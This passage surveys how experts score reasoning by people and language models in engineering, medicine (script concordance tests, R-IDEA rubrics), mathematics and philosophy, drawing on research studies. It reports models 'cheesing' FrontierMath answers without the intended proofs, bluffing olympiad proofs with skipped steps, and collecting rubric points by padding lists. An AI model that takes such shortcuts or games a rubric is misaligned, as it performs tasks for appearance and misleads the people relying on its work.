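Coverage also depends on how much a model writes out. In a further experiment, when the researchers added the governing equations to the questions, coverage rose by about three percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, while their answer accuracy hardly changed. The equations probably led the models to state more of the intermediate values, rather than making them better at engineering.

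### Comparing a judgement with a panel's judgements

Doctors often have to interpret a new fact without being able to calculate how much it matters. Medical schools assess this skill with the script concordance test. Its name comes from the theory that experienced doctors store their knowledge of each disease as an organised "illness script", which helps them judge how well new facts fit.

*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A 63-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with weakness on her left side. The doctor is considering a stroke, then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream every day. The test-taker rates how this fact affects the diagnosis, from −2 (it rules out a stroke, or almost does) to +2 (it makes a stroke certain, or almost certain), with 0 meaning that it makes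 no difference.

There is no official right answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and the credit for each option depends on how many of them chose it:

*credit* = *panel members who chose the option* ÷ *panel members who chose the most popular option*

Suppose six of ten doctors choose 0, three choose +1 and one chooses −1. A test-taker then gets 6/6 = 1 point for answering 0, 3/6 = 0.5 for +1, and 1/6, or about 0.17, for −1. The other two options earn nothing.

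A score of 70% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were wrong. The ten panel members would average only 0.77 on this question. Scoring 100% on the whole test requires picking the most popular option every time, which individual experts rarely do.

The test breaks reasoning down into single updates and scores each one without examining any written reasoning, so a test-taker who answers 0 for a silly reason gets full credit. In *Script Concordance Tests*, guidelines for constructing the test, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) describe the link to reasoning as an inference that test-takers who agree closely with the panel make the best use of the information.

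### How language models do on the test

In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have completed it). GPT-4o scored highest of four models, at 63.6%.

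The published version covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models trained to reason matched or beat students on several exams, but not senior residents or attendings. They chose −2 and +2 too often and did not recognise when a new fact should leave the diagnosis unchanged.

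PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. The evidence is mixed. The reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, which has no such training, but o3, another reasoning model, scored highest. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about models in use now.

### Criticisms of the test

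The best-known criticism is that a test-taker can do fairly well by answering 0 every time. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one test and found that doing this would earn a higher score than most of the people who had taken it got. But that test's panel had only eight members, and earlier research had found scores unreliable with fewer than ten. The recommended minimum for high-stakes exams is 15 panel members.

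Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the analysis on three tests with panels of at least 15 members. Answering 0 to every question scored 52% to 53%, compared with 36% to 43% for random guessing. On the radiation oncology test, this strategy scored slightly higher than the average medical student, who got 51.6%. Gemini's 52.1% is close to the strategy's scores, but the questions were different, so the comparison is only rough.

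The researchers saw no sign that real test-takers answered 0 to every question, and they propose countering the strategy by limiting the share of questions on which the panel's most popular answer is 0. On the radiation oncology test, cutting that share from 24% to below 7% put the strategy's score more than two standard deviations below the average. But those questions test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant fact, so removing them would take away much of the evidence on a skill that language models seem to lack.

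Other critics object to the five-option scale. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* (2019), a review of examinations in German-speaking countries, notes that panel members can misunderstand the options and cites Lineberry's recommendation to use three. However, having fewer options raises the score a person can get by guessing. When Lubarsky and colleagues merged the options into three, random answers scored 44% to 54%.

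A more basic problem is that answers are scored against the panel's opinion. *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026), a study that trained health professionals and tested them this way, says that its scores reflect agreement with the pooled opinion of 13 geriatricians and not with an external reference. Test-takers who know better lose points if most of the panel shares an outdated belief, and if one member misreads a question, anyone who makes the same mistake gets partial credit.

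When experts disagree, partial credit seems fairer than accepting only the most popular answer. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (2026) compared models with an international panel on treatment for early breast cancer. The models and the panel agreed on the first choice in 54% to 64% of cases, and in 77% to 89% when the top two choices counted. Some of that increase is automatic, because a second choice gives a model another chance to match.

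Since panels are hard to assemble, some researchers have tried replacing them. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (2025) used six language models as the experts for a 32-question test. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that models ranked proposals in roughly the same order as an expert consensus but could not reliably tell the agreed proposals from the contested ones. This is a reason for caution, because a script concordance key bases the credit for each option on how far the panel was split.

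### Recording experts' reasoning as a graph

A panel's answers don't show how the experts reached them. *STRICTA* (Dycke, Zečević and colleagues, 2024) recorded the steps experts took to judge the quality of a biomedical research paper, a task with no answer key.

Researchers interviewed a professor and a postdoctoral researcher about how they assess a paper, and turned the answers into a graph of 45 connected steps. At each step, the reader studies a passage or figure, extracts information such as the results in a figure, or draws a conclusion from earlier answers, such as whether the results are plausible. An arrow from one step to another means the later answer depends on the earlier one. All paths lead to a final verdict on the paper.

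More than 40 biomedical researchers and students then worked through the graph for 22 papers, with at least three people on each paper, and gave 4,371 answers. On the yes-or-no steps, agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People agreed most when they extracted information from the paper and least when they drew on their own experience, for example to say which kinds of plot are common in the field. A single reference solution would not show that people agree more on some steps than on others.

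Researchers can also use the graph to estimate how much each step affects the verdict. Dycke and colleagues trained a statistical model on the answers and then changed one answer at a time. Switching "do the conclusions fully answer the research questions?" from no to yes raised the chance of a favourable verdict by 37 percentage points. Clear and concise writing raised it by 20 points, as did relevant conclusions. Whether the figures were of the usual kind made almost no difference. These estimates assume that the arrows in the graph are correct, and two interviews are weak evidence for that.

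The researchers also asked language models to reconstruct the steps from the paper and the final verdict. GPT-4o scored 0.72 out of 1 for matching people's yes-or-no answers, while people scored 0.80 against one another. When GPT-4o received a person's answers to the preceding steps, its score rose to 0.88, which indicates that much of the gap came from early errors that carried forward. The 0.88 is less impressive, however, because a simple majority baseline scored 0.85.

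On automatic measures of factual overlap, however, most of the models scored slightly higher than people. The models restated their inputs at length, which seems to raise these scores, while people wrote down only the few facts that mattered to their decision. A text can therefore resemble an expert's and still reach different conclusions at the important steps.

Everyone who uses the graph has to answer the same questions. This makes answers comparable across people and papers, but it requires reviewers to continue after finding a fatal flaw in the methods, when they might normally stop. The questions also reflect the biomedical field they were written for. When the team adapted them for research on language technology, they found no place for the value of a new dataset, an important criterion in language technology.

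### Valid routes that no expert took

The main objection to scoring by likeness is that a correct trace can lose marks for being different. In a clear example from EngTrace, the question describes a flow with velocity *u* = −*xy* in one direction and *v* = *x*² − 2*y*² in the other, and asks for the vorticity, a measure of how the fluid spins, at the point (1.3, 1.1). Vorticity is ∂*v*/∂*x* − ∂*u*/∂*y*.

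The reference solution substitutes *x* = 1.3 early. It gets 2.6 for the first term and −1.3 for the second, then subtracts to get 3.9. One model first simplified 2*x* − (−*x*) to 3*x*, then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its solution is correct and arguably neater, but it reaches only one of the three milestones because it never states 2.6 or −1.3.

Gull and colleagues respond by also reporting a coverage figure that excludes milestones the judging model labelled "not needed". The vorticity solution then scores 1 out of 1. Across all questions, coverage rises from 89.9% to 98.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 92.2% to 98.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, so most of the milestones these two models appeared to miss were ones their solutions did not need. Coverage for the weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, rises only to 87.2%, so taking other routes explains only part of its low coverage.

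This correction depends on how accurately the model identifies what a route needs. When the researchers tested it with 88 altered values that the responses did not contain, it marked 22 of them as unnecessary. The model can also be too strict. In about a third of their readings of milestones it had marked as missing, experts judged that the solution did not need them. These errors are a good reason to publish both figures, as the researchers do.

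Another reply is to use reference solutions only where most routes pass through the same points. This works reasonably well for textbook engineering, where even the uncorrected coverage of most models is around 90%. It would fail for much of mathematics, since two valid proofs of a theorem may share no intermediate result. When the answer is right but coverage is low, evaluators can also have an expert read the solution before judging the reasoning, to decide whether it took another route or skipped the argument.

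Panels handle differences better because they can credit several answers. However, they can credit only answers that at least one member chose. Suppose 5% of doctors hold a minority view that is correct. A panel of 15 has about a 54% chance of including at least one such doctor, and a panel of 30 has about a 79% chance. Even if it does, the view earns only a small fraction of a point.

None of these replies helps when no expert has solved the problem. The unit distance problem, for example, had no reference solution to take milestones from until OpenAI's model solved it, so a rater could only judge the argument itself.

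## Scoring with professional rubrics in medicine and mathematics

Doctors and mathematicians have long used rubrics (written scoring criteria) to mark the reasoning of trainees and exam candidates. Evaluators now use similar rubrics for AI models. A rubric applies to the written reasoning, unlike a script concordance test.

With a holistic rubric, the expert reads the whole text and gives it one score for overall quality, such as 7 out of 10. With an itemised rubric, the expert scores separate items, such as whether the text mentions how long the patient has been ill, and adds up the points. An itemised score shows where the text lost points, but the expert has nowhere to record a fault that the rubric leaves out. A holistic score can reflect anything the expert notices, but one expert's 7 may be another's 5. Many rubrics therefore include anchors, which are short descriptions of what earns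 each score.

### The R-IDEA scale

Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA, is the itemised rubric that appears most often in studies of medical AI. Schaye, Miller and colleagues introduced it in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (2021) to give trainee doctors feedback on the notes they write when they admit a patient to hospital. It revises an older tool, IDEA, which had the same four parts but no anchors (descriptions of what earns each score). Four doctors read 90 notes over three rounds, discussed differences in their ratings, and wrote anchors to settle them.

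Here is an invented note: "A 62-year-old woman who had a hip replacement three weeks ago has been short of breath since this morning. A blood clot in the lung is most likely, because her pulse is 118 and her left calf is swollen. Pneumonia is less likely."

| Part | Maximum | What earns points | This note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and medical concepts that sum up the details | 3 |
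| Differential diagnosis (the list of possible conditions) | 2 | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, 2 if both are explicit | 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more | 2 |
| Alternative diagnoses explained | 2 | 1 for one objective finding about at least one alternative, 2 for two or more | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 7 |

The summary misses its fourth point because it lists details without uniting them under a concept such as "risk factors for thrombosis". The note scores no points for alternatives because it gives no reason to doubt pneumonia. If the writer added that the woman had no fever and a clear chest X-ray, the total would rise to 9.

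Schaye and colleagues' raters did not have the patients' full records, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. The note above would still score 7 if the woman's pulse were really 78, or if she turned out to have pneumonia. The researchers expected supervising doctors to check accuracy as well, but none of the ten points depends on that check.

The anchors seem to have helped raters agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among three raters was 0.55 on 15 notes with the old tool and 0.84 on 50 notes with the new one. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the raters had helped write the anchors.

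A score of 6 or more counts as high quality. To set this cut-off, the four doctors each named the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. The team then combined the averages with the scores of 252 notes by 30 trainees, so the cut-off depends partly on how well trainees at one New York medical centre wrote. Fifty-three percent of the notes reached it. The notes were weakest on alternatives, averaging 0.49 points out of 2.

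Later studies have changed the cutoff for a "high" R-IDEA score. Kayacan Erdoğan and Babaoğlu (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, counted scores of 7 or more as high. The median scores were 8.5 for a GPT-4 model supplied with treatment guidelines, 7.5 for plain GPT-4 and 7.0 for ten junior residents. Other researchers have used a cutoff of 8. The share of "high" scores may therefore not be comparable between papers.

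### From GPT-4 to full marks

Stephanie Cabral and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). They used 20 simulated cases, each in four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results. GPT-4's median R-IDEA score was 10. According to Solomon's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024), the median was 9 for the 21 attending physicians (range 6 to 10) and 8 for the 18 residents (range 4 to 9).

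The researchers also counted responses that contained incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives the shares as 13.8% for GPT-4, 12.5% for attending physicians and 2.8% for residents, even though the residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores. Diagnostic accuracy was similar for the model and the physicians, so GPT-4's advantage was in how fully it set out its reasoning.

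Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same 20 cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. It got the full 10 points on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 for GPT-4 and 28 for attending physicians in the earlier study. With nearly every response at the maximum, the scale can't show whether the next model is better.

The prompt may explain part of this result. It called for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which are nearly the four parts of the scale. The model's lead was less clear on a measure that the prompt did not spell out. Doctors had listed the dangerous conditions that nobody should overlook in each case, and o1-preview typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians named. However, this comparison used 18 cases, which may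 be too few to detect a real difference.

### Nine steps in kidney medicine

R-IDEA covers the path to a diagnosis but not what the doctor does next. *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole process into nine steps, from summarising the patient's problem to planning for a sudden change in condition. Four nephrologists chose ten complex cases from more than 100 published reports, and the team got permission to use nine. The models received each case in three stages: the first findings, the test results, and the treatment and its outcome.

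The nephrologists scored the responses without knowing which model had written them. They gave each step 0 if it was incorrect, 1 if it was reasonable but not ideal, and 2 if it was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.57, OpenAI's o3 7.39, DeepSeek-R1 7.13 and Llama 4 Maverick 6.23. These scores apparently add the four raters' marks together, for a maximum of 8. But the paper also reports averages of exactly 8.00 with some spread, which would be impossible if 8 were the maximum, so the order of the models is easier to trust than the scores themselves.

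The models scored highest on summarising the problem and on updating the diagnosis after the test results, averaging 7.50 on both. They scored lowest on proposing the first list of diagnoses (6.56) and on planning treatment (6.58). In one case, a patient with a kidney disorder suddenly developed nocardiosis, a bacterial infection, and the models did not change their treatment plans enough. A score for the final diagnosis would not have shown this. But the gap between the best and worst steps is less than one point, and the nephrologists often disagreed, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on more than nine cases.

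### High marks and long lists of complaints

In *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026), five Austrian physiotherapy lecturers rated Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on five cases of low-back pain. The models had to plan the first examination, interpret further test results and propose a treatment. Because some of the raw reasoning traces were inaccessible, the models were prompted to summarise their reasoning step by step. The lecturers gave holistic ratings from 0 to 10 for conceptual reasoning, completeness, correctness, relevance and usefulness.

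All median ratings were 8 or 9. On the scale for conceptual reasoning, 6 to 8 means "competent" and 9 or 10 means "proficient". The researchers found no significant difference between the models.

They also asked the lecturers what was weak in each response and how it differed from their own reasoning. The answers were much less favourable. The lecturers praised the clear structure but found the reasoning "checklist-like", without the clinical gut feeling an experienced therapist uses to decide which explanation to pursue first and which tests to skip. They also felt that the models planned care without involving patients and took little account of their fears, goals or daily lives.

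Some of these complaints describe definite faults. DeepSeek-R1's advice was meant to reduce a patient's fear of movement, but it also told the patient to brace the abdomen, which works against that aim. The o3 model prescribed detailed exercise doses that nobody could set without watching the patient move. The lecturers would have cut Gemini's long lists of treatments to three or four per phase.

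Other complaints have more to do with the task. The models received a written case and had to produce a plan in one reply, so they had no patient to question or reassure. The lecturers also knew they were reading a machine's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to notice a lack of empathy. Knauer and colleagues think prompts that mention the patient's values and worries would fix some of these problems.

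The high scores are hard to interpret because the lecturers' ratings barely agreed, and on conceptual reasoning they did not agree at all. The written comments are more useful than the scores because a developer can act on a specific criticism, such as that a plan has too many exercises.

### Reasoning scores that separate two models

Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 patients with blistering diseases of the mouth. For each patient, the models saw a photograph and the patient's history and chose among four diseases. The right answers came from tissue tests, which the researchers withheld from the models. Two specialists in oral medicine rated the models' reasoning as poor, acceptable or good.

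| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 184 (92%) | 172 (86%) |
| Key features correctly identified | 184 (92%) | 172 (86%) |
| Reasoning rated good | 122 (61%) | 80 (40%) |
| Reasoning rated acceptable | 78 (39%) | 116 (58%) |
| Reasoning rated poor | 0 | 4 (2%) |

The models differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy and by 21 points in the share of responses with reasoning rated good. The 21-point gap depends on where the specialists set the boundary between acceptable and good. The gap in the share of responses rated at least acceptable was 2 points.

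Claude got 16 diagnoses wrong, and the specialists did not rate the reasoning behind any of them as poor. Gemini got 28 wrong, and the specialists rated the reasoning behind at least 24 of those as acceptable or good. These ratings may be fair, because most of the errors confused two diseases that look alike in the mouth and that doctors often can't tell apart without tissue tests. A specialist with only the photograph might reason the same way and make the same mistake.

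The row for key features is more suspect because its totals are the same as those for correct diagnoses, and so are the numbers of cases in which only one of the two models succeeded. The specialists may have credited a model with finding the key features whenever it named the right disease, in which case this rating provides no information beyond answer accuracy.

### Where good reasoning scores go with poor results

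The widest gap between reasoning scores and results comes from a test in which models had to request the facts of each case. For *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time, such as a blood count or a biopsy, before committing to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

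The 32 models averaged 56.3% on overall accuracy, which gives equal weight to the diagnosis, the list of alternatives and the treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68.1%. The researchers also obtained R-IDEA scores for 1,008 traces from 17 of the models. These averaged 8.2 out of 10, and 91.1% of the traces scored 6 or more.

The 91% is the share of traces above a cut-off, while the 56% is an average mark that includes partial credit and covers 15 more models, so the two are not directly comparable. In the paper's results, models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect), although its abstract says that reasoning scores "decorrelated" from accuracy. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the scores, and one researcher checked a sample of 50. Two of the three highest-scoring models were also Claude models, so the grading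 may have been biased towards Claude models. The paper treats the Claude texts as full traces, although Anthropic's guide says that Claude 4 models return summaries, which may be tidier.

The models in the paper got 89% of the available R-IDEA points for the differential diagnosis, but only 43.6% when the researchers compared their lists of alternatives with those of haematologists. A model gets full R-IDEA points for an explicit, ranked list, whether or not it contains the right conditions.

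In the last round, the models requested only about a quarter of the available information, down from 57% in the first, and often left genetic results unread. The share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% to 41.6%, partly because the last round required a more specific diagnosis, but R-IDEA scores rose slightly for most models. A model can explain the findings it has very well and still get the case wrong because it never requested the decisive test, an omission that no R-IDEA item covers.

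### Mathematicians read a model's private working

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to study 29 raw traces that OpenAI supplied from its model o3-mini-high. The model had been working on problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard questions whose answers a program can check. The mathematicians rated several qualities from 1 to 5 and added comments.

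Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer. The mathematicians agreed that the model knew a lot of mathematics, and on about two-thirds of the traces they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. It was less good at using those results in new ways. One mathematician compared it to a keen graduate student who can name many theorems and authors but hasn't absorbed the material. Another saw it try a few favourite ideas and make no real progress after that.

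About 75% of the traces (about 22) contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas or web addresses that do not exist. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six of the 13 right answers came from traces with hallucinations. As with most of the false steps in the physics solutions, these right answers may not have depended on the hallucinations.

A more serious fault was "cheesing", Epoch AI's term for getting the answer without the reasoning that the problem was meant to require. In one case, the model noticed a pattern, correctly guessed that it always held, and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove the pattern. A substantial minority of the right answers involved some cheesing, though the mathematicians saw none in more than half.

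The survey is small, and o3-mini-high is far behind current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The faults the mathematicians looked for are still worth checking for.

### Marking full proofs

When the answer is a proof, contestants can't score well by reaching the right result without valid reasoning. At the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants write full proofs for six problems, and markers give each proof up to 7 points, for a total of 42. The marking scheme lists the partial results that earn points, but the markers also have to decide whether the whole argument holds. A complete proof gets 7 whichever route it takes, and a correct guess without a proof gets little or nothing.

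In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experienced olympiad contestants marked models' proofs for the 2025 USAMO within days of the contest, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. The models in the first test, including o3-mini-high, averaged less than 5% of the points, although many had scored highly on contests that require only a numerical answer. Their proofs skipped essential steps, sometimes dismissed as trivial, and generalized from a few small cases without justification, the same error the FrontierMath readers had noticed.

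Gemini 2.5 Pro, released soon afterwards, did better on the same problems, scoring about 25%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's own coordinators marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. These results cannot be compared directly with the USAMO scores because the problems, models and markers were different. But they show that models could by then write proofs that satisfied strict markers, so the earlier scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

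### Is it better to reason like a human?

Epoch AI also asked the mathematicians to rate how human the reasoning looked, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a mathematician's). The ratings varied widely by mathematician and by trace. The model seemed human when it tried small experiments, apparently out of curiosity. It seemed much less human when it repeated over and over that it had finished, occasionally doubting itself and redoing the arithmetic.

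Human-like reasoning has practical benefits. An expert can check a familiar argument faster and may have a better idea of where it is likely to go wrong. In the physiotherapy study, much of what the lecturers called intuition was the ability to choose what matters most, a skill that helps the patient.

But some human habits are faults, and a rater scoring likeness to a human might have to give points for them. Braitsch and colleagues describe their models as making the mistakes of inexperienced doctors, settling on an early idea and stopping the search once they had a plausible explanation. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 212 still were in the last. Some of o3-mini-high's strengths were also among the least human things about it, such as its knowledge of so many branches of mathematics.

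The comparison is also a little unfair to the model, because mathematicians publish finished proofs without everything they thought on the way. Epoch AI admits that their unedited thoughts might sound neurotic too, though probably not as repetitive.

Human likeness therefore seems to be a poor criterion for quality. Where it matters, raters can score the underlying reason directly, such as whether the steps are easy to check or whether the plan puts the most useful treatment first. The endless repetition is bad because it wastes time, and it would be just as bad if people did it. Olympiad markers don't use the criterion, and they give a valid proof 7 points even if no human would have thought of it.

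### Thorough writing and good thinking

R-IDEA was built to assess documentation, which gives an advantage to a model that writes everything down. Schaye and colleagues suggest that trainees scored low on alternative diagnoses because they spent less time explaining them, not because explaining them takes a different skill. If that is right, a busy doctor who considered three alternatives but wrote down only one would score lower than a model that listed all three without weighing them properly.

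The problem is worse when a rubric has many items and no penalties. Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on five cases about managing a patient's care. It scored 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary resources. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the version later published in *Science*, allenlimd objects that the rubric adds up points across 22 items and subtracts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model that suggests everything can collect most of the points and outscore a doctor who orders only the two tests that matter. In a hospital, needless tests cost money and can harm patients.

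This criticism probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A model still has to identify which tests might be relevant, and GPT-4, which also tends to write at length, scored only 42% on the same cases. But the published totals don't separate the effect of judgement from the effect of length.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues that raises the same doubt. Fifty physicians worked through diagnostic cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 to help. Blinded experts scored both groups with an itemised rubric that gave points for findings for and against each diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that the physicians used poor prompts or dismissed good suggestions. The physicians may instead have taken the model's advice but written out fewer findings. The trial did not test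 any of these explanations.

Evaluators can deduct points for padding, as Braitsch and colleagues did when they scored the lists of diagnoses. If the haematologists' list had five conditions, only a model's best five counted, and the model lost a point for each condition beyond the tenth. This discourages a model from naming fifty diseases, but the model can still make ten guesses for five places without losing points.

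*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which aims to measure how well the facts of a case support a diagnosis. According to the paper, rubrics such as R-IDEA do not do this directly. The study used a small language model to calculate how predictable each proposed diagnosis was given the case report, across 392 reports. Correct diagnoses were usually more predictable than the average wrong one, but the method did not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above the strongest wrong one. A common disease name is also easier to predict than a rare one, whatever the evidence.

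Thoroughness has some value of its own, because the next doctor on the ward relies on the note and can check a written reason for rejecting pneumonia. But R-IDEA has no separate mark for whether the reason is true and relevant to the case. An expert who knows the patient could add that mark in a few minutes, and would catch the note with the wrong pulse.

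## Rating arguments on questions with no agreed answer

Evaluators cannot report answer accuracy on a question such as whether people have free will, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically check its answer and there is no widely accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, even while the answer is unknown, because researchers broadly agree on how to find out. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, researchers can prove that a set of fairness conditions is contradictory, but they cannot prove which conditions a fair system needs.

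Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wants models that can help people think about the risks of AI. Emery Cooper points out that much of this work concerns systems more capable than any human, which have no obvious precedent to learn from. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) disagrees with the team's aim, arguing that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current models safe.

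### Why experts rate critiques and not conclusions

The team's dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), consists of positions, critiques and ratings. A position is a text that makes a claim, usually with an argument for it, and a critique is an attempt to refute the position. Experts rate how well the critique succeeds, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

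Cooper and colleagues use the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it. Bob could object that our moral intuitions about the trolley problem, where saving several people means sacrificing one, seem to depend on more than the consequences. Or he could object that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection is more central and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice was only talking about finite cases. This is why the experts rate a critique of a particular text instead of an objection in general.

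The researchers admit they can give little theoretical justification for this approach, but they offer some evidence. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. This is good evidence that people can agree on what matters to a debate, but weaker evidence that they can agree on how strong an argument is. Two philosophers may both take the trolley problem seriously and still disagree about whether it refutes utilitarianism.

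Raters also can't entirely avoid judging conclusions. If a position depends entirely on the existence of God and the critique denies that God exists, the rater has to take a side. The team found that this caused much less disagreement than differences over what a text meant.

### Two critiques of one argument

Philosophers have long debated whether a statement about what ought to be can follow from statements about what is. One position in the dataset offers a proof that it can. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The position's author claims that both premises are purely descriptive, because the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

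Three experts rated two critiques of this argument. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The other is that the second premise has to imply a moral claim for the argument to work, namely that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

Each rating runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the three experts' ratings in the same order throughout.

| Dimension | What the expert judges | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
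|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the disputed claims were false | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
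| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because that premise only reports a belief. Someone who rejects morality altogether could accept that Aunt Dahlia holds it. Both critiques conclude that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought". The experts gave one almost no marks and the other almost full marks, but a grader who looked only at the conclusion would have to score them the same.

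Even in this clear case, the experts did not follow the rubric exactly. Two of them gave the critique of premise 1 a correctness of 0, which means that every statement is wrong, but the critique contains the true statement that the argument is logically valid. One of the two also gave it a strength of 0.1, although the rubric requires a critique with a correctness of 0 to have a strength of 0. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that the second decimal place of a rating means little.

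Under the rubric, experts also read the position fairly literally. If the position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the reply that the first system elects extremists has a centrality of 0. When a position is ambiguous, experts judge the critique mainly by the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject dualism", adds no strength. Neither does a point so obvious that anyone holding the position would already have accepted it, such as that a policy might have unnamed disadvantages. Experts are not supposed to mark a critique down because they had thought of its objection before reading it.

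### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

Centrality and strength are both proportions. A centrality of 0.5 means that refuting the disputed claims would refute half of the position, and a strength of 0.5 means that the critique refutes half of those claims. Multiplying them gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, which is a quarter in this example.

Suppose, as in one of the rubric's examples, a position is that *X* and *Y* each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough to make *Z* true. The chance of *Z* is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If a critique refutes *X*, only *Y* is left and the chance falls to 50%. The position has lost a third of its support for *Z*, so a critique aimed only at *X* has a centrality of 1/3.

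If that critique succeeds completely, its strength is 1 and the product is 1/3. Suppose another critic refutes *X* in the same way and adds a worthless argument against *Y*. This critique disputes everything that supports *Z*, so its centrality is 1, but it refutes only a third of that support, so its strength is 1/3. The product is again 1/3, as it should be, because both critiques do the same damage to the position.

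Experts often can't tell how to divide the credit between how much of a position a critique attacks and how well it does so. For example, a critic might complain that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a test that every voting system should pass. If approval voting does fail the test but the test is unimportant, one expert could say that the critique attacks the whole system weakly, and another could say that it proves a minor point perfectly. The product of the two ratings is about the same either way, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare raters or score models.

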